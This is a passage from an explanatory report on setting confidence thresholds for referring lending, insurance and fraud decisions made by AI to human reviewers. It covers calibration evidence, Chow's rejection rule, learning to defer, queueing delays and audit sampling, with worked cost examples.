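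Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested such signals on a financial task. Three small open models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters each, answered about 6,100 questions from FinQA, a set of questions about the filings of large American companies. Each question required the model to find figures in a filing and calculate something from them, such as a percentage change. Wang did not ask for a stated percentage, but used a close relative of it, showing each model its own answer and measuring the probability it gave to "True" over "False". This table gives the AUROC of each signal:

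| Model | Token probability | True/False self-check | Agreement over eight repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.651 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.705 | 0.703 | 0.820 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.651 | 0.657 | 0.724 |

Agreement was the best signal for two of the three models, though it requires eight extra answers to every question. It can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. When all eight repeats agreed, 15% to 23% of answers were wrong. In many of these, the model had the right figures but did the wrong calculation. In others, it missed a figure it needed, for instance by reading the wrong year. A lender that skipped review whenever the repeats agreed would miss all of these errors.

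Wang also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activations. Checking the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe ranked most likely to be wrong caught 45% of the errors, compared with 37% using the self-check and 20% using random selection. For Llama, the probe had almost no advantage. A probe also has to be retrained for each task and needs access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a model from a vendor usually lacks. Larger models may behave differently.

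Another weakness of token probabilities is that they depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four sets of general questions and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while the models' stated confidence stayed at 0.702. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt changed which of the two signals was better. An insurer that refers answers below 0.7 to a person may therefore need a new threshold when an engineer rewrites the prompt, even if the model stays the same.

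A model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to get and varies the most in quality. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 commercial models 200 four-option questions, three times each. Someone who guesses every answer and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than the guesser, and the worst scored 0.367. These scores are a poor guide to how today's models handle invoices. Newer models have replaced many of those tested, and the questions were deliberately odd (one asked for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book).

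The pattern of the errors matters more for referral. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that commercial models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore send people too many easy cases and too few hard ones. Small models can be worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct.

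Training can help. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined repeated answers with the confidence stated in each, and its training method cut the ECE from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in training. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE fell from 30.5 to 18.2 percentage points, which is still about as high as the untrained model's ECE on familiar questions.

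Results on financial work are encouraging but not good enough to rely on without local testing. *Pinocchio* (2026) estimates the uncertainty of models whose internals are hidden. In its finance example, reviewing the half of the answers with the lowest scores caught 83% of the errors and missed the other 17%. *VERA-8B* (2026), an audit-risk model for American company filings, handled 258 of 310 test filings automatically and got five wrong, an error rate of 1.94%. It still failed its own certification test. With so few filings, five mistakes are consistent with a true error rate above 4%.

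There is less evidence on insurance claims. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype that reads medical records, but it leaves the calibration of the prototype's confidence scores, and when those scores should trigger human oversight, to future research.

### Wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

Even without a confidence score, a model can decline to answer, and the firm can refer those cases to a person. How well this works depends on how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue in *AA-Omniscience* that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they penalise a wrong answer no more than a missing one. Their own benchmark penalises wrong answers.

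The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the current version, which has 3,000 factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November 2026 rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models.

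These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all answers. Suppose two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first, with a rate of 59%, gets 177 of the other 300 wrong and leaves 123 for a person. The second, with a rate of 4%, gets 12 wrong and leaves 288. The second is much safer in an automated process, but it creates more than twice as much work for reviewers.

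The rate can change sharply from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The rate also depends heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same day. AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, so its figures don't measure how often a model misreads a payslip it has been given.

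A newer class of products, called decision models, is closer to what a lender needs. They choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. Artificial Analysis ranks them with a score that takes confidence into account:

*score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)*

p is the probability of the chosen option, and c is 1 if that option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with p = 0.95 scores about 5 points out of 100, and one with p = 0.55 scores about 35. Artificial Analysis describes the score as the payoff from answering above a threshold and sending other cases elsewhere, averaged over every possible threshold. But a lender uses one threshold, so the model with the best average may not be the best for that lender.

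The top models scored about 73 on the index in November 2026. Nearly a third of the index comes from a test with 1,500 documents, including receipts and invoices, in which a document counts as correct only if all 15 answers about it are right (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This standard is demanding but realistic for loan files. If software reads each of 15 fields with 95% accuracy and the errors are independent, it gets the whole document right only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46). The number of reviewers a lender needs will therefore depend heavily on whether it applies a 0.95 referral threshold to each field or to the whole file.

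## How to set the threshold for referral

The right threshold depends on what a wrong decision costs, what a review costs and how often the reviewer is wrong, so 0.95 may be too high for one kind of decision and too low for another. C. K. Chow derived the basic rule in 1957 for pattern recognition. A machine reading printed pages, for example, could withhold its answer on a doubtful character and leave the character for a rescan or a person. Chow's 1970 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), restates the rule and shows how errors fall as the machine withholds more answers.

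### Chow's rule

Chow compared the costs of a correct answer, an error and a rejection, which means withholding the answer. The machine should reject when the probability of its best answer is below 1 − t, where

*t = (cost of rejection − cost of a correct answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)*

For a lender, rejection in this sense means referring the case to an officer. The lender pays for the officer's time, and the officer may still get the case wrong. Let q be the system's confidence (assumed to be calibrated), L the loss from a wrong decision, c the cost of a review and e the share of cases that reviewers get wrong. A correct decision costs nothing. If the lender automates the decision, its expected loss is (1 − q)L. If it refers the case, its expected loss is c + eL. It should therefore automate when

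*(1 − q)L ≤ c + eL*

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the threshold:

*q ≥ 1 − e − c/L*

Suppose a review costs $40 and reviewers are wrong 3% of the time:

| Loss from a wrong decision | Review cost as a share of the loss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| $2,000 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| $20,000 | 0.002 | 0.968 |

The threshold rises with the loss from a mistake but stays below 0.97, even when that loss is $1 million, because reviewers are right 97% of the time. Replacing a decision that is 98% likely to be right with a reviewer's judgement would increase errors on average, and each error costs more when the stakes are higher.

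A lender that wants a higher threshold for its largest decisions has to improve its reviews first. Suppose a slower review costs $120 and is wrong only 1% of the time. If a mistake costs $20,000, the threshold becomes 0.984. The slower review costs $80 more than the faster one and avoids two more errors per hundred cases, so it is worthwhile when a mistake costs more than $4,000.

When errors are due to chance, an officer reading the same file does no better than the system. In that case e equals 1 − q, so referral only adds $40 to the cost.

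### Different losses need different thresholds

Suppose a lender refers a decision to a person whenever the system's confidence is below 0.95. One customer asks for a small increase in a credit limit, where a mistake costs $500, and the confidence is 0.92. Automating the decision has an expected cost of $40, while review costs $55, including the cost of the reviewer's own errors. The lender refers the request and is $15 worse off on average. Another customer applies for a home loan, where a mistake costs $20,000, and the confidence is 0.96. Automating this decision has an expected cost of $800, compared with $640 for review. The lender automates it and is $160 worse off on average.

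The threshold also depends on whose losses the bank counts. A wrongly refused hardship request might cost the bank $500 and the customer $20,000. The bank will set the threshold at 0.89 if it counts only its own loss, or at about 0.968 if it includes the customer's.

Costs can vary within a product too. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a referral cost that varies by case, so a lender could set a lower threshold for files that take an officer two hours to read. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a form of the rule that works for mistakes of different sizes, which is to refer a case whenever the expected loss is at least the cost of referral. Suppose software reading a payslip has a 10% chance of a mistake that would cost $100 and a 1% chance of one that would cost $20,000. Its confidence would be 0.89, which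 doesn't reflect the size of either loss. The expected loss is $10 + $200 = $210, nearly all of it from the less likely mistake.

A lender that sorts applicants by their risk of default needs two thresholds, which are symmetrical around 0.5 when both kinds of error cost the same. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a referral costs a fifth as much as an error, so the system refers every case with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The model only has to place a case in the correct band, so it does not matter whether a probability is really 0.88 or 0.96.

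When the costs differ, a lender's thresholds imply a price for each kind of mistake. Let p be an applicant's chance of default, and suppose a referral costs $90 on average, including the reviewer's errors. The lender should

- approve if *p × (cost of a wrong approval) ≤ $90*
- decline if *(1 − p) × (cost of a wrong refusal) ≤ $90*

The hypothetical lender from earlier approves applicants below 3% and declines those above 10%. Those thresholds make sense if a wrong approval costs $3,000 and a wrong refusal costs $100. If the lender put the cost of a wrong refusal at $200, it would decline without review only above 55%. This calculation is simplified, because the cost of a referral will vary with risk and the lender may have legal reasons to decline risky applicants. But a lender that has never put a figure on wrong refusals can work out the cost its thresholds imply and ask whether it would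 defend that figure in public.

All of this assumes the probabilities are accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes a partial remedy, using separate thresholds for different classes of output. A similar approach would help the insurer whose software reads typed invoices correctly 97% of the time and handwritten ones 79% of the time, but gives both a recalibrated confidence of 0.88. A single threshold of 0.95 sends all these invoices to staff. With a separate threshold for each type, the insurer could automate the typed invoices and refer the handwritten ones.

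### A lender with 10,000 applications a month

The next example uses invented figures throughout. A lender receives 10,000 applications a month, and a wrong decision costs $2,000. As before, a review costs $40 and reviewers are wrong 3% of the time. The system's decisions fall into four bands:

| Confidence | Applications | Share wrong without review | Wrong decisions without review |
|---|---|---|---|
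| 0.99 or above | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 1,200 | 10% | 120 |
| Below 0.85 | 800 | 25% | 200 |

The lender can choose among five policies. The total cost includes both the reviews and the wrong decisions that remain:

| Policy | Automation rate | Share of automated decisions that are wrong | All wrong decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100% | 4.1% | 410 | $820,000 |
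| Refer below 0.85 | 92% | 2.3% | 234 | $500,000 |
| Refer below 0.95 | 80% | 1.1% | 150 | $380,000 |
| Refer below 0.99 | 60% | 0.5% | 150 | $460,000 |
| Review everything | 0% | None automated | 300 | $1,000,000 |

For example, if the lender refers everything below 0.95, officers review 2,000 applications and get 60 wrong. The system gets 90 wrong among the other 8,000. The 150 errors cost $300,000 and the reviews cost $80,000.

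The cheapest policy uses the threshold that the formula gives for a $2,000 loss. Raising the threshold to 0.99 adds 2,000 reviews but does not reduce total errors, because officers and the system are each wrong on 3% of those applications. Reviewing every application costs more than reviewing none, though it produces fewer errors overall. In the top band, officers would make 180 errors, compared with the system's 30.

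The example assumes that reviewers are wrong equally often in every band, which is doubtful because files that are hard for the software may well be hard for officers too. Review is worth its cost only if officers' error rate is at least two percentage points below the system's, since the $40 cost of a review is 2% of the $2,000 cost of an error. Officers can therefore be wrong on at most 23% of files in the lowest band and 8% in the band from 0.85 to 0.95. If they are actually wrong on 15% of files in the lowest band and 9% in the next, referring both bands costs $716,000 and referring only the lowest costs $692,000, so the best threshold drops to 0.85 even though the software hasn't changed.

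### The curve of error against automation rate

Some firms can't agree on what a mistake costs. They can start from a target error rate instead, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) do in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Selective classification is the study of models that may decline to answer. Researchers in the field plot the error rate among automated decisions against the automation rate, which they call "coverage". For the lender above, the error rate is 4.1% at full automation, 2.3% when 92% of decisions are automated, 1.1% at 80% and 0.5% at 60%.

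*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to use the curve. A firm can cap the error rate and automate as many decisions as the cap allows, or it can fix the automation rate and make as few errors as possible. A firm with a set number of reviewers will probably fix the automation rate.

Chow proved that the slope of a closely related curve is the threshold. If the probabilities are exact and the threshold is 0.95, the least confident case the system automates has a 5% chance of being wrong. Most automated cases are well above the threshold, so their average error rate is lower (1.1% in the example). A manager who takes a 95% threshold to mean a 5% error rate will expect more than four times as many errors as actually occur.

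The slope is also why each extra referral prevents fewer errors than the one before. The lender's first 800 referrals include 200 wrong decisions, or one in four. The next 1,200 include 120, or one in ten.

Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are exact, a firm can calculate its error rate from the share of cases rejected at each threshold, without checking any answers. If an audit finds far more errors than calculated, the confidence scores are too high.

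The curve comes from a limited number of test cases, so a threshold may look safe only by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv designed a procedure that allows for this. It sorts cases with known answers by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle, and calculates the highest plausible true error rate given the errors among cases above that threshold. If this upper limit is below the target, the procedure tries a lower threshold. Otherwise, it tries a higher one. It repeats this until it finds the lowest threshold that meets the target.

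They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, using a network that classified about 93.5% of images correctly. They used about 5,000 images to choose the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error rate of 5%, the network answered 96% of the check images and was wrong on 4.9% of those. With a target of 1%, it answered 79% and was wrong on 0.9%. For each target, the chance of exceeding the target error rate was at most one in a thousand, provided that new images resembled those used to choose the threshold.

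A lender can do a simple version of this by hand. If it checks 299 randomly chosen automated decisions at a fixed threshold and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1% (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). If it finds one error, it needs to have checked 473 decisions for the same confidence. If it tries several thresholds and keeps the one with the best results, it needs to check more, because each try is another chance for a threshold with too high an error rate to pass by luck.

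Unlike the cost formula, a target error rate for automated decisions leaves out the errors that officers make, so a lender can meet it by moving errors from the software to the staff. Suppose the lender's board allows no more than 1% of automated decisions to be wrong. Of the thresholds in the example, only 0.99 meets this target. The lender then spends $80,000 a month more than at 0.95, and its customers still receive 150 wrong decisions.

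The curve would be the best possible if the confidence scores ranked every wrong decision below every right one. In the example, 9,590 of the 10,000 automated decisions would be right, so with perfect ranking the lender could refer just 410 applications and automate the rest without error. Instead, it refers 800 and catches fewer than half of the errors. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace this kind of shortfall to five causes: outcomes that nobody could predict from the data, a model too simple for the task, scores that rank cases in the wrong order, too few test cases, and practical problems such as a change in the incoming cases.

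Recalibration does little to improve how confidence scores rank files. In one set of experiments, temperature scaling made the scores more accurate but did not improve their order. A lender with enough staff to review 2,000 files a month would therefore review mostly the same 2,000 after recalibration. To choose more useful files to review, the lender needs better scores, which it could get, for example, by comparing several models' answers.

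### Learning to defer

The methods so far choose cases by how likely the system is to be wrong, and assume reviewers are equally good at all cases. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the system also learns which cases the reviewer handles well or badly. In their example, a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment should still decide those cases itself, despite its uncertainty, if the doctor is even worse at detecting them.

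A single confidence threshold treats two applications with the same confidence alike, even if review would lower the expected cost of only one. Suppose both have a confidence of 0.90 and a mistake on either would cost the lender $2,000, so automating either decision has an expected cost of $200. In the first, the software had trouble reading a blurred payslip, which an officer can settle by calling the employer. Officers are wrong on 2% of such cases, so review has an expected cost of $80, including $40 for the review itself. In the second, the applicant's income comes from a family trust, and officers misjudge 15% of such cases. Review then has an expected cost of $340, so the lender should automate the decision or find a specialist.

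Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the objective as one loss for the whole system. Let r be 1 if the system refers a case and 0 if it decides the case itself:

*system loss = average of [(1 − r) × loss from the model's decision + r × loss from the person's decision]*

If every error costs the same and reviews are free, the best rule is to refer a case when the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. If each review costs c, the best rule is the lender's formula with a value of e that varies from case to case. Madras and colleagues proved that when the person's expected loss is the same on every case, as the lender's table assumed, learning to defer reduces to ordinary rejection with a fixed cost.

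This loss is hard to minimise directly, because a small change to the model may alter no decisions, without showing which way to adjust it. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth loss that leads to the same decisions given enough data and a flexible enough model. They added "refer" to the model's possible answers. Training rewards the model for giving the correct answer a high probability and, when the person got the case right, for giving "refer" a high probability too. The model therefore learns to refer the kinds of cases that the person handles well and it does not.

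Training the model and the referral rule together lets the model specialise. In one example, a simple model cannot fit two groups of cases at once, and the expert handles one group perfectly. The best plan is to refer that group to the expert and train the model on the other. If the model is instead trained on all the cases and referral is added later, it is mediocre on both groups. Across 200 randomly generated versions of this problem, joint training was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than adding referral later.

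### What deferral needs and what it has achieved

To learn when to defer to a person, the system needs the details of each past case, the correct outcome and the person's decision. Lenders seldom have all three, because they don't learn whether declined applicants would have repaid, and they have officers' decisions only for the cases they referred. A lender that has never shown its officers a high-confidence file cannot know how well they would judge one. To find out, it would have to send them a random sample of these files and record their decisions before showing them the system's answer.

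Mozannar and Sontag tested a method that needs fewer human decisions. They had human labels for only 5,000 images, so they trained a second model to predict where people go wrong and used its predictions to make up for the missing labels on 50,000 others. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 95.2% for an average human labeller and 95.1% for a simpler method that trained separate models of the machine's and the person's accuracy and compared them.

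But the more accurate system referred 48% of the images, while the simpler one referred only 21%. For every 10,000 images, it made about 2,780 more referrals and 120 fewer errors. At $40 a review, the extra accuracy is worth paying for only if an error costs more than about $930. The experiment did not count the cost of referrals, so the more accurate system may not be the better choice for a lender with expensive reviewers.

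Most of the other evidence uses simulated people. Madras and colleagues used records of criminal defendants and of patients, and trained a second model to stand in for the human decision-maker. In one test they gave this simulated decision-maker extra information but made it unreliable for some groups, so it was less accurate overall than the main model. The deferring system learned to refer more cases from the groups that the simulated decision-maker handled well, and the best combinations were more accurate than either model alone. A lender could therefore benefit from referring cases to officers who are less accurate than its software on average, if it knows which kinds of cases they judge better.

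Combining a person and a model can also make discrimination worse. Mozannar and Sontag's classifier for abusive posts wrongly flagged harmless posts in African-American English more often than other harmless posts, by 23 percentage points. The gap was 3 points for their simulated reviewer, but it rose to 45 points for the whole system when the simpler method divided the posts between the two. Their own method was not significantly better. A lender that has tested its software and its officers separately still needs to test them together.

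Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), who work mainly at the fraud-detection software company Feedzai, came closer to banking in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. They object to training the model and the referral rule together. A jointly trained model is weakest on the cases it would normally refer, so it will do badly if reviewers are away and it has to decide those cases itself. Their method trains the fraud model on every case and separately trains a model of how often each analyst is wrong. This needs only one analyst's decision per case, which is what a bank normally has. A third program then assigns cases without exceeding the number each analyst can handle.

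They tested it on synthetic applications for bank accounts, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. In their main setting, they assumed that rejecting an honest applicant costs about 6% as much as accepting a fraudster. With nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The improvement is modest, and real analysts may be harder to predict than simulated ones. The 6% comes from a target for the share of honest applicants a bank may reject, not from a measurement of how much rejection harms them.

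### Teams and tired reviewers

Recent research has relaxed the assumption of a single reviewer who never changes. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) addresses a weakness in earlier training methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's, which may fail to find an error-free combination of model and referral rule even when one exists among their options. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with teams whose members change, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who are too busy to take every case.

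*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that accounts for changes in a reviewer's accuracy during a shift. The system learns how accuracy usually changes over the shift, and one version also uses the reviewer's recent results. On CIFAR-10, with simulated reviewers based on three real people's accuracy over time, this raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. With the three people's recorded answers, the improvement was clear for two and too small to be sure of for the third. Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern, which a lender could learn from its own records.

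If the lender's officers are wrong on 3% of files in the morning and 8% in the late afternoon, the threshold for a $2,000 loss falls from 0.95 to 0.90 over the day. An application with a confidence of 0.92 would get human review at 10 a.m. but not at 4 p.m. Changing the threshold this way minimises the lender's expected cost on the day, but it would be hard to explain to the afternoon applicant. The lender could hold the file until morning if the decision can wait, or give its officers shorter shifts.

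Mou and colleagues also warn that a system that takes over when the reviewer seems unreliable reduces human oversight, which is dangerous if the model is making the mistakes. They add that the system gets information about the reviewer's performance only from the cases it refers, so if it refers very few, it may not detect that the reviewer has recovered. They suggest referring an occasional case to check. This would also give a lender some of the decisions on high-confidence files that its records lack.

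## What more review costs and what it buys

The hypothetical lender with 10,000 applications a month did best by referring every application with confidence below 0.95, which took 2,000 reviews. Suppose it has enough officers to review only 1,200.

### Room for 1,200 reviews

The officers should start with the 800 applications below 0.85, where the system is wrong most often, and then take 400 of the 1,200 between 0.85 and 0.95. They will get 36 of their 1,200 files wrong. The system will get 80 wrong among the 800 files they never reach in the second group, and 90 among the 8,000 above 0.95. That makes 206 wrong decisions and a total cost of $460,000, compared with 150 wrong decisions and $380,000 when the lender had enough staff. (It would do slightly better than this by picking the 400 least confident files instead of any 400.)

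The return on a review falls quickly as confidence rises:

| Confidence | Share the system gets wrong | Share officers get wrong | Errors avoided per review | Value of a review at $2,000 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.85 | 25% | 3% | 0.22 | $440 |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 10% | 3% | 0.07 | $140 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 3% | 3% | 0 | $0 |
| 0.99 or above | 0.5% | 3% | −0.025 | −$50 |

At $40 a review, the lender pays about $182 for each error it avoids in the lowest band and $571 in the next. Both are well below the $2,000 an error costs, so it should hire more officers. Another 800 reviews a month would cost $32,000 and prevent 56 wrong decisions that would have cost $112,000. The lender could pay contractors up to $140 for each of these reviews without losing money. Once those 800 reviews are covered, more officers of the same quality would add nothing.

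A manager who can't hire may ask the existing officers to read all 2,000 files in the time they now spend on 1,200. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, they would have 18 minutes for each file. Reading all 2,000 at that speed produces fewer errors than reading 1,200 carefully only if the officers' error rate stays below 5.8%.

When staff numbers are fixed, they determine the threshold. Suppose applications rise by a fifth and the lender hires nobody. The lowest band now has 960 files, which leaves reviewers time for 240 of the 1,440 in the next band. An applicant's chance of human review in that second band falls from one in three to one in six, though nothing about the applicant or the model has changed.

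### Waiting for an officer

Even a lender with enough officers on average will have a queue, because files arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. The simplest formula for it assumes one officer, random arrivals and review times that vary a good deal:

*average wait before a review starts = average review time × u / (1 − u)*

Here u is utilisation, the share of the officer's time spent reviewing files. At 80% utilisation, the average file waits for 4 review times, and at 95% it waits for 19. If a review takes half an hour, the average wait rises from 2 hours to 9.5, which is more than a working day. An officer who can read 16 files a day reaches 80% utilisation with 12.8 files a day and 95% with 15.2, so 2.4 extra referrals a day make the average wait nearly five times as long.

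Sharing a queue helps a lot, because one slow file then holds up only one officer. Even so, the standard formula for several servers shows that with five officers, the average wait rises more than sixfold, from about half a review time at 80% utilisation to 3.5 review times at 95%. The idle 20% of officers' time keeps the queue short, though a manager may see it as waste in a staffing budget.

The $40 cost of a referral can therefore change, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* treats it as depending on the state of the queue. If a long queue adds $60 in delay costs to each referral, the lender's threshold for a $2,000 loss falls from 0.95 to 0.92.

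The harm from a delay depends on what the customer is waiting for. A home buyer whose contract sets a date for arranging finance can lose the house if the officer approves the loan even a day late. Other applicants go elsewhere. At Upstart, an American online lending marketplace, automated applications turned into loans about three times as often as those that needed manual steps, according to its *2024 Annual Report*. Delay probably explains only part of that gap, since the applications that needed manual work may also have had more missing documents and doubtful incomes.

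An insurance claimant can't easily go elsewhere. A family with a storm-damaged roof may be paying for temporary accommodation while rain damages the house further, and their policy may not cover all of these costs. The insurer can limit the harm by approving emergency repairs at once and leaving the rest of the claim for the assessor.

For payments, the deadline can be much shorter. Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, settles transfers within seconds, and the paying bank can't reverse them. The bank may hold a suspicious transfer for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulated this system with a team of six fraud analysts. If no analyst reached an alert in time, the payment went through, so a long queue meant that payments were approved without review. Under a fixed referral rule, 52% of alerts expired when the analysts' hours were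 spread evenly across the day, but only 2% expired when the same number of hours followed the daily pattern of payments.

The exact percentages depend on assumptions, including a median of six minutes per review, for which the researchers found no public source. But the improvement required no extra staff. Reviewing cases before the money leaves also matters. In one Brazilian case, criminals moved R$863,000 through four rounds of transfers in under five hours, and in 2025 the central bank's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the value of accepted fraud claims.

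Zeimarani and colleagues also compared two referral rules. One used fixed thresholds and blocked the highest-scoring payments outright, while the other referred fewer payments as the queue grew. The fixed rule did better with six analysts but lost its advantage with three, a swing of about 11% of the value of the victims' transfers. A bank that cuts its fraud team therefore needs to retest its referral rule.

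### Thousands of alerts, most of them false

Fraud is rare, so even an accurate model produces mostly false alarms. Take one million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. The model flags 80% of the frauds and 0.5% of the genuine payments:

| | Payments | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Genuine | 999,000 | 4,995 | 994,005 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,795 | 994,205 |

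Only 14% of the 5,795 alerts are fraud. At six minutes each, analysts need about 580 hours to review them all. If the alerts come from one day's payments, that takes 77 people working seven-and-a-half-hour shifts with no idle time, or 97 at 80% utilisation.

The number of alerts depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. Doubling the amount of fraud would raise alerts by 14%, while doubling the share of genuine payments the model flags, from 0.5% to 1%, would raise them by 86%. A small loss of accuracy on genuine payments can therefore overwhelm a review team that could handle twice as much fraud.

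The bank could instead raise its threshold. Suppose the model then flags 70% of frauds and 0.25% of genuine payments. Alerts fall to about 3,200, of which 22% are fraud. The bank saves roughly 2,600 reviews and misses 100 more frauds, or one more for every 26 reviews saved. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the size of the frauds and who pays for them.

### Checking cases that nobody reviewed

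At either threshold, analysts never see the frauds that the model failed to flag, and the lender's high-confidence mistakes also go unreviewed. To find out how common these errors are, a firm has to review a random sample of the cases it would otherwise leave alone.

As in the earlier calculation, if the lender reviews a sample of 300 of its 6,000 applications with a confidence of 0.99 or above and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 1%, or nearly 60 wrong decisions. The actual rate in the example is 0.5%, or 30 wrong decisions, and a sample of 300 has a 22% chance of including none of them (0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22). To lower the upper limit to 0.5%, the lender would need to review 598 applications and find no errors.

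If the lender can do only 1,200 reviews a month, using 300 of them to sample the top band leaves 300 fewer for files with confidence scores between 0.85 and 0.95. Each of those reviews would have prevented 0.07 errors on average, so sampling leads to about 21 more wrong decisions a month, or 252 a year. Sampling is still worthwhile because it can reveal a fault in the top band. A fault that raised the error rate there from 0.5% to 5% would add 270 wrong decisions a month, and the sample would contain about 15 wrong decisions. If sampling ends one such fault a month sooner, it prevents more wrong decisions than it causes in a year.

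Random sampling works much less well for rare events. Among the 994,205 payments that the bank did not flag, 200 are fraudulent, and a random sample of 300 has only a 6% chance of containing at least one. The bank learns about most of these frauds from customer complaints. It can also sample more heavily just below its threshold, where missed frauds are more likely, as long as it allows for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall rate.

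Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, tested how much sampling is worthwhile. In the method tested, analysts review every payment at first. The bank starts approving low-scoring payments automatically once random audits have shown that few enough of them are fraudulent, and keeps auditing a share of them. Deng ran this method on 334,125 online payments with known outcomes, allowing up to 2% of automatically approved payments to be fraudulent and assuming each audit result arrived three days late.

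| Share of payments audited at random | Share of payments that people reviewed in total |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Auditing 5% of payments produced too little evidence, so more payments stayed with analysts. Above 10%, the audits took more time than they saved. The best rate differed for other data, reaching 20% for a set of European card payments when results arrived immediately.

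On one day of the test, the method approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments automatically and sent 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Audits made up nearly two-fifths of the day's reviews. The review workload averaged about 24% of payments but went above 30% on roughly one day in eleven, so a team sized for the average would have had a backlog.

The age of the evidence also matters, which was part of APRA's objection to occasional samples. Deng's method can add an allowance for how much the error rate might have changed since the audits. When the bank assumed that the rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day (1% of the 2% limit), the share of payments it could approve automatically fell from 84% to 53%. The right allowance can't be calculated from the data, and Deng leaves the choice to the firm. The test also used the recorded outcomes as audit results, so it didn't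 account for mistakes by auditors.

### Dividing the work among analysts

In the examples so far, any officer could take any file, but real teams have limited hours and different strengths. Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, have studied how to assign cases under those conditions. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) published a dataset of decisions by 50 simulated fraud analysts on synthetic bank account applications. They tested ways of sharing out the work in 300 scenarios, varying the team, the number of absentees, the size of each batch and the share of applications that people could take.

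In the simplest method, software declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next highest to analysts at random until they reached capacity, and accepted the rest. Each missed fraud counted as a loss of 1 and each wrongly rejected customer as about 0.05. With no analysts, the total loss was 918. With a mixed team, the loss averaged 757 across eight settings when analysts could take 20% of applications, and 754 when they could take 50%.

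Reviewing the first 20% of applications therefore reduced the loss by 161, and reviewing the next 30% reduced it by only 3 more. The extra applications had low fraud scores, so there was probably little fraud left to find, and the analysts made mistakes on honest customers. The lender's table shows the same pattern, but its numbers were invented to illustrate it.

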